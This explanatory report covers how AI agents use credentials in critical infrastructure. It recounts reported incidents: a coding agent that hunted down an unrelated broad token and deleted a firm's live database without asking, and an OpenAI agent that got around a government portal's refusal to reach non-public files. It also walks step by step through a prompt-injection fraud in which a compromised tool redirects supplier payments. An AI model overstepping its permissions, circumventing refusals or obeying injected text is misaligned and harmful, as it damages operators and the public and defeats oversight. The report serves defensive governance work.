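# Governing AI agents in critical infrastructure: credentials, changing systems and the standards proposed for them

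## AI agents, credentials and critical infrastructure

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. Hospitals, banks, utilities and government services are starting to use agents for work that staff do by logging in and changing something, such as a record or a setting. To do that work, an agent, like an employee, needs a key or account that the organisation's other software will accept.

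Most rules for AI in critical infrastructure were written for predictive tools, an older kind of product that outputs a forecast, score or classification and leaves the action to a person or a separate program. Security reviews are mostly designed on the assumption that the software will be the same a few months later. Both assumptions hold less well for agents, and regulators and standards bodies are now trying to work out what should replace them.

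### Critical infrastructure and the computing inside it

Since 2001 American law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), this is still the statutory definition that policymakers cite most. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates federal work across the 16 sectors listed in its *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*: chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; the defence industrial base; emergency services; energy; financial services; food and agriculture; government services and facilities; health care and public health; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; transportation systems;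 and water and wastewater. The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 lists eleven sectors. Its list overlaps heavily with the American one but adds space and leaves out dams and chemicals.

Critical infrastructure sectors are broad categories. When the Department of Homeland Security asked states to nominate important assets in the mid-2000s, its database grew to 77,069 entries, including petting zoos and water parks. A later, stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. A claim that an agent is deployed in critical infrastructure could therefore refer to a chatbot that answers billing questions at a power company or to software that can open a circuit breaker.

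These organisations also use two kinds of computing. Office IT handles information: email, billing, personnel files, patient records. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as pumps, breakers and valves. Staff can take a billing server offline to patch it, but they often cannot do the same with a controller on a running turbine, which may stay in service for decades. If billing fails, staff can usually restore the data from a backup, whereas an OT failure can flood a street or cut off its power. The two are still connected. For example, a maintenance scheduling system is part of IT, but the work it schedules is done on physical equipment.

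### One utility, two systems

An electricity utility might have a substation with two transformers that can each carry 40 megawatts. Every afternoon, a model would forecast the next evening's peak load and show the number to a human dispatcher. This model is an ordinary predictive tool. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, lists demand forecasting among the jobs utilities now give to AI, and a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper is shifting towards AI-driven forecasting with Google.

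One day a faulty weather feed leads the model to forecast a peak of 37 megawatts when the true peak will be 47. The dispatcher may notice the error, because last night's peak was 46. Even if she doesn't, no equipment changes state until she acts on the forecast.

Suppose the utility adds an agent that reads the forecast, opens work orders and changes settings through the utility's own software. One transformer can carry the forecast load of 37 megawatts, so the agent opens a work order to take the second out of service for overdue maintenance and changes the load-transfer settings so that the first carries everything. The next evening the first transformer has 47 megawatts on it, seven more than its rating. The forecasting error is the same with or without the agent, but the agent has turned it into two entries in two systems. Because the entries were valid and made under a valid account,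 neither system rejected them. A real utility would have protective equipment and an outage-approval desk that could stop this. Governance rules must settle questions such as whether the agent's work still has to pass through that desk.

### What an agent consists of

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain describe the parts of an agent in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The central part is an AI model, usually a large language model. It is connected to tools (in the utility's case, functions for reading the forecast, creating a work order and writing a setting), outside data, and a memory where the system keeps notes between steps. The operator supplies instructions, for example to keep every transformer under its rating and never to schedule work on the line that feeds the hospital.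 The last part is its permissions, which determine what the utility's other systems will let the agent do.

The model only produces text. A surrounding program sends it the instructions, the goal and a list of available tools, and the model returns a structured request, such as one to create a work order for the second transformer. The program passes that request to the work-order system with a credential attached, adds the reply to the model's text, and starts the next round. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, describe this as a loop of observing, reasoning, acting and updating memory that continues until some stopping condition holds. They point out that the loop creates problems that don't arise when a model answers once and stops, because errors can accumulate from round to round and some of the actions may be irreversible.

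Instructions and permissions offer different protection. An instruction such as "Never touch the hospital line" is just more text for the model to process, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may bypass such instructions to reach an objective. A permission is enforced outside the model. If the settings software blocks the agent's account from writing to the hospital line, the write fails whatever text the model produces.

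### How a credential works

A credential is a key, token, password or certificate that a system accepts as proof of who is acting and what they may do. Authentication checks who is making a request, and authorization separately checks whether that party may take the requested action.

When the utility's agent starts a job, its software presents a secret to an identity server. The server checks the secret and issues a token, a string of characters that the software attaches to each request so that it doesn't have to send the secret every time. The token carries a list of scopes, which name the operations it covers. For example, it might let the agent read and create work orders but not delete them. The token also has an expiry time, after which other systems reject it and the software must request a new one. An administrator can revoke the token earlier if something goes wrong. Revocation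 can lag, however, because some systems verify a token's signature without checking with the issuer that the token is still valid. A stolen token may keep working on those systems until it expires.

Many tokens work for whoever holds them, so the receiving system cannot tell the agent from a thief. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, attackers can steal keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. The intruder then acts under a trusted identity, which makes the activity hard to detect. Service accounts add to the problem because they belong to programs instead of people. No employee is there to notice a strange login or approve it on a phone, and the password may still work after the person who set it has left. The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and organisations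 to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the task is complete.

Least privilege means granting only the access a task requires, and only for the duration of the task. As an example of a failure, the agencies describe a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

Delegation means giving an agent part of a person's or system's authority so that it can act on their behalf. For example, a dispatcher asks an agent to book a repair crew for Tuesday, and the agent makes the booking using her authority. If the agent uses her login, the log will show that she made the booking herself.

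In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A phishing email, for example, might include a line telling an email-monitoring agent to download malware. This works because the model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The agent's credential is genuine, so a login check will not catch the attack. Least privilege won't stop it either, but it limits how much the hijacked agent can reach.

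Organisations check systems with this kind of access in several ways. A periodic assessment is a review or audit at fixed intervals, often yearly. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product or organisation met a named standard when the body examined it. Continuous monitoring means automated or frequent checks of the running system between formal assessments. Assessments and certificates describe a system as of a certain date, so they can become outdated when an agent's models, tools or permissions change.

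### Where agents are at work in 2026

Regulators do not have a clear picture of how much utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of it twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that officials called the order one of the first of its kind in the country, and names facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as growing uses. The commission wants to know which types of AI the companies use, such as machine learning or generative AI. It is unclear whether the filings will cover agents separately.

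In October, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and the state's consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator for an inquiry. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reported that Tong's office knows the utilities use AI, but that the extent is not public. Tong wants an account of each system and how humans oversee it. Some utilities might struggle to provide this, because an expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why. The expert's estimate is not based on a survey.

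The most detailed account of agents on a power grid comes from a company that sells them. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by Salah Khuhro, a senior vice president at the grid software supplier OATI, describes a system in daily use at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which is also the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States. Power plants and transmission owners in that region send CAISO more than 700 new requests a day to take equipment out of service, and analysts spend about 40 hours reviewing the requests for each day of outages. One agent produces a nightly report that flags anomalies, another answers questions about operating procedures with citations, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts as conditions change. The system processes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, and human reviewers keep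 final authority.

A CAISO employee presented this work at an engineering conference in Montreal, which makes the claim that the system is live more credible. The public figures still come through the vendor, and they measure speed. Khuhro does not say how often the agents miss a dangerous outage. The agents read, compare, flag and answer questions. In the two-transformer example, they would work alongside the outage-approval desk rather than replacing it.

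Duke Energy's case is better supported in one respect, because the utility has confirmed it. Duke's engineers use agents in interconnection studies, which a utility carries out before connecting a new power plant to the grid. The agents prepare data and run parts of the workflow, while conventional simulation software does the physics. A Duke manager says in T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* that engineers lead the work and make all the final engineering decisions. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells the product, says it cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours. This is planning work, and a mistake would normally have to get past a good deal of engineering review before it affected any equipment.

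Other tools are at an earlier stage. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, has built a language-model assistant that summarises control-room alarms and answers operators' questions in plain English. It offers the assistant free for testing, but this does not show that control rooms rely on it (EPRI, 2026).

Beyond these cases the material is mostly sales literature and prediction. In a slide deck for the grid industry, Amazon Web Services (2026) lists a crew dispatch agent, an energy trading agent and a "grid control room co-operator" as use cases, but does not show that any utility runs them. The data company Databricks expects agents first to make recommendations that operators must approve, then to handle routine decisions and flag unusual ones, and eventually to operate autonomously within set limits. Even Databricks calls a direct jump to full automation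 premature and potentially dangerous. Deloitte (2026) cites a January 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40 per cent of power and utility control rooms will have adopted AI by 2027. The forecast covers AI in general, not just agents, so a tool that summarises alarms or forecasts load might well count.

The former CIA official Jennifer Ewbank makes a stronger claim in an HSToday opinion piece, *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*. She writes that AI systems are already managing energy distribution and manufacturing controls, but names no utility or plant. Her closest example is AlphaEvolve, a Google agent that recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources, which is different from running a grid. She is more specific about health care, describing an Amazon agent, available to more than 200 million Prime members, that interprets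 laboratory results and supports prescriptions without a clinician in every routine exchange. The six agencies also state that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure, but the scenarios in their guidance are hypothetical. In July 2026, Al-Refai and colleagues wrote more cautiously that agents are "increasingly proposed" for critical engineering domains.

There is little public evidence of agents controlling physical processes. In the documented electricity cases, agents prepare material and people decide. None describes a named utility letting an agent open breakers or change equipment settings on its own. This is weak evidence that no utility does so, because two states are only now asking their utilities what they run. The electricity cases also provide little evidence about waterworks, hospitals or banks. An agent can do serious damage without access to operational technology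 (OT) if it has write access to customer accounts or patient records through a credential broader than its task requires.

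## Three incidents: Drift, PocketOS and the Medicare portal

Access controls failed in a different way in each of three incidents between August 2025 and June 2026. Thieves stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent, and used them to copy data from companies that had installed it. An agent working for PocketOS, a small software firm, found a token with far broader permissions than the firm's founder knew and used it to delete the live database. An OpenAI agent read non-public files on an Australian government portal without any credential. Only the portal belonged to a public service, and none of the incidents involved equipment such as pumps or breakers. But people on several sides have described these incidents in more detail than anyone has yet described agents inside utilities.

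### Drift: stolen tokens, August 2025

Companies put Drift on their websites to answer visitors' questions and pass likely buyers to salespeople. Its owner, Salesloft, sells software to sales departments. To be of much use, Drift needed access to records in other systems, especially Salesforce, the online service where many companies keep their customer lists, sales and support requests.

The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another without seeing the user's password. An administrator at the customer logs in to Salesforce and approves the kinds of access Drift requests. Salesforce then issues a short-lived access token for Drift's requests and a longer-lasting refresh token, which Drift uses to get a new access token whenever the old one expires. A single approval can therefore keep the connection working for months without another login. The supplier holds its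 customers' tokens, so a break-in there can expose many customers at once.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025), Google's advisory on the thefts, dates the activity from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. The attackers used Drift's tokens to query Salesforce. They counted each customer's accounts, users, potential sales and support cases, and exported large volumes of records. Google's researchers think the attackers mainly wanted more credentials, because they then searched the exported data for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Support cases can contain such credentials because people asking for technical help sometimes paste in a password or a key.

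Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, though not all of them necessarily lost data. The theft also went beyond Salesforce. On 28 August Google added that the attackers had taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The email tokens' narrow permissions limited the damage. They worked only for accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, so the thieves could not use them to open anyone else's mail at the same company.

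The attack bypassed most of the customers' own defences. Passwords and codes sent to a phone protect the login, but the thieves used stolen tokens instead of logging in. According to Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025), Salesforce accepts such tokens as trusted, so whoever has one can keep getting in without stealing a password or getting past a multi-factor check. A company firewall would not have helped either, because the requests went straight from the attackers' machines to Salesforce without crossing the customer's network. Google found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform, which had responded to valid tokens. Many of the internet addresses Google listed belong to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Customers might have blocked requests from those addresses by setting their Salesforce accounts to accept Drift's tokens only from Salesloft's own servers.

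Salesloft held the tokens, but its customers and Salesforce could also block their use. A customer could have disconnected Drift from its own Salesforce account, but it had little reason to until someone told it about the theft. Salesloft and Salesforce could revoke the tokens for all customers. The security company Field Effect reports that Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August. The next day, twelve days after the earliest known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Revoking the tokens shut out the thieves but also disconnected Drift from Salesforce for its paying customers.

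The attackers deleted their query jobs to hide their activity, but Salesforce's logs survived. An administrator reading them in mid-August would have seen Drift, an approved product, making queries with a valid token. The signs of the attack were Tor addresses and a few unfamiliar program names, which Google published so that customers could search for them. Google, Salesforce and Salesloft notified the affected organisations. Each organisation then had to work out whose details were in the exported records and whether the applicable privacy law required it to notify those people.

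Drift's AI had no part in the theft that Google describes. The attackers did not trick the chat agent, and it took no unexpected action. A predictive tool that ranked likely buyers from the same Salesforce records would also have needed a token to read them, and the thieves could have used that token in the same way. But agents often need permission to change records as well as read them, so a thief with an agent's token could do more damage by altering a customer's data as well as copying it.

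### PocketOS: a deleted database, April 2026

Car-rental businesses use PocketOS's software to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the database behind it. The founder, Jer Crane, doesn't state the date directly in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, but he places the deletion one day after a 23 April post by his hosting provider, Railway.

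The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into credentials that didn't match. Without asking anyone, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a customer's data. This required a token, which the agent searched for and found in a file unrelated to the task. It sent a single request, and Railway deleted the volume that held the live data, which Crane says took nine seconds.

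Crane afterwards asked the agent why it had done this. Its reply listed the rules it had broken and included a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls the reply a confession, but it is weaker evidence than that, because a language model produces such an explanation after the event, as a plausible answer to the question, and it may not match whatever led to the request. There is better evidence that the rules existed, since Crane says they are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's. One of them banned destructive commands in git, a program for managing versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the rule did not strictly apply, although its purpose was clear. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the real barrier has to be in the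 token and in the provider's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands. The same difference between an instruction and a permission came up with the utility's hospital line.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's powers could have been limited. Crane created it to add and remove web domains, and says nothing warned him that it could also delete data. He considers every Railway token "effectively root", with unlimited powers. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that this token had account-wide scope, the broadest available, and that a customer could instead limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, such as staging. He concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced one with more access than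 the job needed.

Crane seems to have been wrong that Railway offered no narrower scopes, as Railway's account is more specific. But he also complained that he couldn't limit a token by operation, which Abdelwahab's list only partly addresses. Workspace and project tokens limit where a token works, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe a way to restrict either kind to domain changes. A token confined to staging would have saved the live database, but one meant for changing the live service's domains might still have been able to delete its storage. After the incident, a Railway customer who posts as sungkhum asked the company what it would change, in the thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and another user replied there that scoped keys "would be nice".

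The accounts also differ on what was lost, mostly because Crane wrote his within about a day and a half. Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters and the businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

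Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data-centre failure, and according to Abdelwahab, the agent's request had only made the backups look unavailable to the customer. The deletion of the database "and all its backups" therefore fairly describes what Crane could see that weekend, but PocketOS did not lose the data permanently. It did lose more than a day of normal service and had to do a lot of manual work.

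PocketOS was also lucky that its agent deleted a whole volume, which Railway treats as an event in its own infrastructure and covers with a snapshot. That safeguard might not have applied if the agent had emptied the tables and left the volume in place. Another Railway customer later wiped a live database with a command run inside the database and asked for the same rescue. The reply in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* was that the two situations were very different.

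PocketOS itself held the credential, in a file on a developer's machine. The Daily WTF, a site about programming blunders, criticised the company for storing such a powerful token there. The agent had no identity of its own at Railway and used a credential that a person had created for another purpose. Crane could presumably have revoked the token beforehand, but he did not know he had a reason to. Revoking it after the agent sent its request would not have helped, because the damage was done within seconds. A delay works better against this kind of action. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, and the company has now extended that window to deletions made through the API.

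Railway could not have told from the request that anything was wrong. Abdelwahab writes that the API carried it out just as it would a command from a person or an automated deployment script. Railway's records would show a valid token and a valid command. The evidence that no person had asked for a deletion was in the agent's session, on PocketOS's side. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive publicly on the social network X within ten minutes, and dealt with his customers one by one. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions any legal duty to report the incident to an authority.

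A predictive tool could not have deleted the volume on its own. At worst it would have misdiagnosed the mismatch and recommended the deletion, which a person would then have had to carry out. People can make the same mistake. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer with two conflicting volumes deleted the wrong one through the same API and asked for help in the forum thread *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026). The customer's post doesn't mention an agent. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the API deleted data immediately and permanently and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Railway had therefore seen the hazard before the PocketOS deletion. The PocketOS case differed in that no one intended a deletion, no one was working in the affected environment, and the agent used a token that a developer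 fixing a staging problem would have had little reason to look for.

Railway now points customers towards a dedicated connection for agents, with a fixed set of tools, short-lived tokens and a choice of which projects the agent can reach. Abdelwahab claims that an agent using it cannot go rogue. Even if that is right, the protection covers only agents that use the connection. The PocketOS agent sent its request directly to the API with an old token from a file, and another agent could do the same on any machine where such a token is still stored.

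### The Medicare portal, June 2026

Services Australia administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and runs a separate statistics portal where researchers can look up aggregate figures. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending as part of evaluating an unreleased model. The agent used the portal normally at first, but when the portal refused it certain information, it found a way around the refusal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

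OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had entered the portal through the public interface, without a private account or password. It had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patient records or personal information, taken credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. Most of this comes from the company's own review. Albanese said the available evidence pointed to no broader compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

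In September Albanese named three sites besides the portal that the agent might have interacted with. His deputy, Richard Marles, said those contacts appeared "entirely normal" and had reached only public information. The government tabled emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on those documents, reports that the agent first tried to get non-public data from one of the three sites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and turned to the Medicare portal after that failed. Marles could still be right that the agent obtained only public information from the three sites, but it is hard to call an attempt to get non-public data normal.

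The documents also allow a fairly exact timeline. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) fills some of the gaps using reports in the Guardian. All times in the table are Australian Eastern.

| When | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am (18 June in the United States) | The agent gets into the portal | Information Age |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally | Information Age |
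| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tip-offs from the public | Information Age |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox | Information Age |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency | Information Age, Bot Mutiny |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security officials learn of it | Information Age |
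| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | Bot Mutiny |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach | Cyprus Mail |

The widely reported delay of 84 days runs from 18 June, the American date of the access, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. Measured in a single time zone, it was 83 days. For about 54 of those days, as far as the documents show, neither OpenAI nor the government knew about the incident. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed past runs, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. For the other 29 days, OpenAI knew and didn't tell Australia. A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened those 29 days but not the first 54, which depended on someone noticing the incident. The government then took twelve days to ask OpenAI a question.

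OpenAI has given two reasons for its delay. It wrote that it had wanted to complete its investigation and then send agencies a detailed account. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave the other on 6 October at a Sydney hearing of a parliamentary inquiry into AI. Asked why the company had not gone directly to ministers, he said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. His answer fits the choice of inbox but doesn't explain the wait very well, because technical staff usually want to hear about an open vulnerability as soon as possible. Until Services Australia fixed the portal, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it.

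Kwon apologised at the hearing and promised changes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that OpenAI will now notify an affected party at once, even with partial information, and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. He also told the committee that the company monitors models in real time during training and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet improperly. As evidence he cited a different hack, affecting the New South Wales government, which OpenAI had reported the week before, within 48 hours rather than 83 days. Either an OpenAI agent had got into another Australian government's systems after the June breach came to light, or the company had only just found an older case. It is unclear from KBC's report which. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar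 breach of Australian government sites.

In this case there was no credential to hold or revoke. Services Australia could have repaired the portal or taken it offline, and OpenAI could have stopped the agent, but each first needed to know about the access. OpenAI had the evidence in its records, among what it described as billions of agent evaluation and training runs. There is no public account of what the government's logs recorded. Albanese said in September that investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the access.

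A predictive tool would not have breached the portal. A model that forecasts medical spending works on the figures it is given, and if some are missing, it gives a worse forecast or an error. The portal's weakness had nothing to do with AI, and a human hacker might have found it too. Kwon called the breach "not super sophisticated". But a human hacker would have had to want to break in, whereas the agent was given a research question and, when it met a refusal, looked for a way around it.

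### What Australia has decided since

Nobody appears to have had a clear legal duty to report the access. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report on the Australian government's response, says AI companies currently decide whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring disclosure.

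On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident and accepted all of them. The third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This is more tentative than CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, which reported that companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation creates no new duty and sets no start date. Any binding rules would be in legislation that the government intends to introduce in 2027. The legislation would set up an AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies that refuse independent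 checks of their models or don't notify the government rapidly of cyber incidents.

The review also suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence. As Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes it, a company would commit the offence if an AI model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The proposal addresses a difficulty with hacking offences, which usually depend on what a person knew or intended. OpenAI says it did not intend the breach, and no court has tested how existing Australian law applies to it. The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation. When a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

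The government has not released the full review, apparently for national security reasons. Marles said the review shows that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections in place". Outsiders can't compare that claim with the review's explanation, if it contains one, of why no government system detected the access in June.

### How far the private cases carry over to infrastructure

A theft like Drift's could happen in much the same way on the office side of infrastructure, because hospitals, banks and utilities also buy software from suppliers that keep tokens for many customers. Suppose the company behind the utility's work-order agent stored tokens for fifty utilities. One theft could open fifty work-order systems, and none of the utilities would see a strange login. With read access, a thief could learn which lines were out of service and when. With write access, he could create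 or cancel jobs. He might also find a password for remote access to plant equipment in the notes on an old job, much as the Drift attackers searched exported records for keys. Google's advisory describes no such step into a physical system, so this part is conjecture.

Revocation would be harder for a utility. When Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token in a day, their customers lost a sales tool. If a supplier revoked an agent's credentials while it was rescheduling an evening's maintenance, some work orders would reflect the new plan and some the old, and staff would have to sort them out by hand before peak demand. Operators can prepare for this only if they have kept people who know how to do the job without the agent.

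PocketOS is a less direct guide because it was a small company that kept its live data and its visible backups in the same place. A large bank or hospital group ought to separate its test systems from its live ones and keep copies elsewhere, which lowers the odds of the same accident. But old tokens with broad powers, left in files, are still common, and so are agents that can read files and send requests. The consequences could also be worse. Crane's customers pieced their bookings together from payment records and emails while cars and drivers waited. A hospital ward that lost its medication records for 30 hours would find them much harder to reconstruct, and patients would need their next doses in the meantime.

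Railway's main remedy, a 48-hour window for undoing a deletion, suits records of every kind, including a hospital's, but most physical actions have no equivalent. A utility can restore the settings on its two transformers from a backup, but not a transformer that has burned out. For actions that can't be undone, the check has to come before the command, as it does when an outage-approval desk reviews a work order.

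The Medicare breach applies directly to critical infrastructure, although its effects were mild. The portal was an old stand-alone system with aggregate statistics, and no payment or patient's care depended on it. Of the three incidents, this is the only one in which the affected organisation had no connection with the agent. Services Australia hadn't bought it or given it a token, so rules about how an agency manages its own agents would not have applied. An agent working on someone else's question could also reach the customer portal of a water company that has decided against using agents.

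## The Five Eyes guidance and the case for treating agents differently

On 1 May 2026, a week after PocketOS lost its database, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint advice for organisations that decide to run agents. The agencies' countries make up the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance. The law firm Mayer Brown, in a note on Mondaq, counts over 100 recommendations in 30 pages and calls it the first Five Eyes cyber security guidance specifically about agents. The guidance doesn't have the force of law, although the firm thinks it may influence what regulators expect.

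The NSA (2026), one of the two American agencies that co-wrote the guidance, announced it as a guide to the "unique risks" of agentic AI. Whether the risks are unique matters for policy because, if an agent is just another automated program with a password, existing security rules already cover it and organisations mostly need to follow them.

### Five groups of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with an invented scenario. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when someone else gets hold of its identity. The scenario for this group, about a procurement agent, is the most instructive and is described below.

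Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation puts a system together. In the agencies' example, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation adds another supplier's scheduling component without reviewing its access, and the system checks permissions only once, at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on the old approval and calls account functions that should require a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves on to the agents handling billing and refunds, because the network doesn't properly separate them from the first agent.

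Behaviour risks concern what the agent itself does. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates because they require a restart. Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent meets a goal as written but defeats its purpose. In the agencies' full scenario, a patching agent can write to almost any file. An insider who isn't in the IT group asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. That example would fit just as well under privilege, because the agent did what someone asked and the mistake was to let a patching agent delete logs.

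Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside data. For example, a planning agent can hand a vague subtask to a second agent, which hands it back, and the messages multiply until the system runs short of computing resources. Parts of the system then fail, one agent makes up an answer, and the next treats it as fact. Tools also create risk because models choose them partly by their descriptions. The agencies warn that models more often pick tools with persuasive descriptions, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones.

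Accountability risks appear when someone tries to find out what happened. If planning, retrieval and execution agents together approve a wrong payment, the evidence may be spread across several long, repetitive logs. Rerunning the task may not reproduce the error, since the same prompt may lead to a different action.

The groups overlap, so they work better as a checklist than for classifying incidents. The PocketOS incident belongs under privilege because the token was broad, and under behaviour because the agent went looking for a token. The agencies themselves call for shared threat taxonomies.

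### The procurement agent

In the privilege scenario, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in its workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments, without setting off any alerts.

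The agencies don't say what the tool is or how the attacker words the requests. Suppose it converts suppliers' PDF invoices into plain text. The attack might then go like this:

1. A genuine invoice for $48,000 arrives, and the agent sends it to the converter.
2. The converter, which the attacker now controls, returns the text with an extra line stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the contract record needs the new account number.
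3. The model reads this line along with the rest of the invoice and requests the change. The contract system checks the agent's credential, sees that the agent may edit contracts, and makes it.
4. The agent approves the invoice. The payment system compares the account number with the contract record, and they match.
5. A second agent, which schedules payments and trusts the first one's approvals, sends the money to the attacker.

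The attacker had no permission to edit a contract or approve a payment, and didn't steal a credential. The log shows the procurement agent updating a contract and approving an invoice, which is its ordinary work. An auditor would find a valid identity, two permitted actions and an amount that matches a real bill. She could not discover the fraud without the text that the converter returned, which the payment system never received.

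A fraud-detection model in the same office would be a predictive tool. The planted line might distort its score for that invoice, but the model couldn't edit the contract. Least privilege would also have stopped this version of the attack at the third step, because an agent that approves invoices doesn't need permission to change suppliers' bank details.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The problem is much older than language models. Hardy (1988) named it in *The Confused Deputy*, after an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

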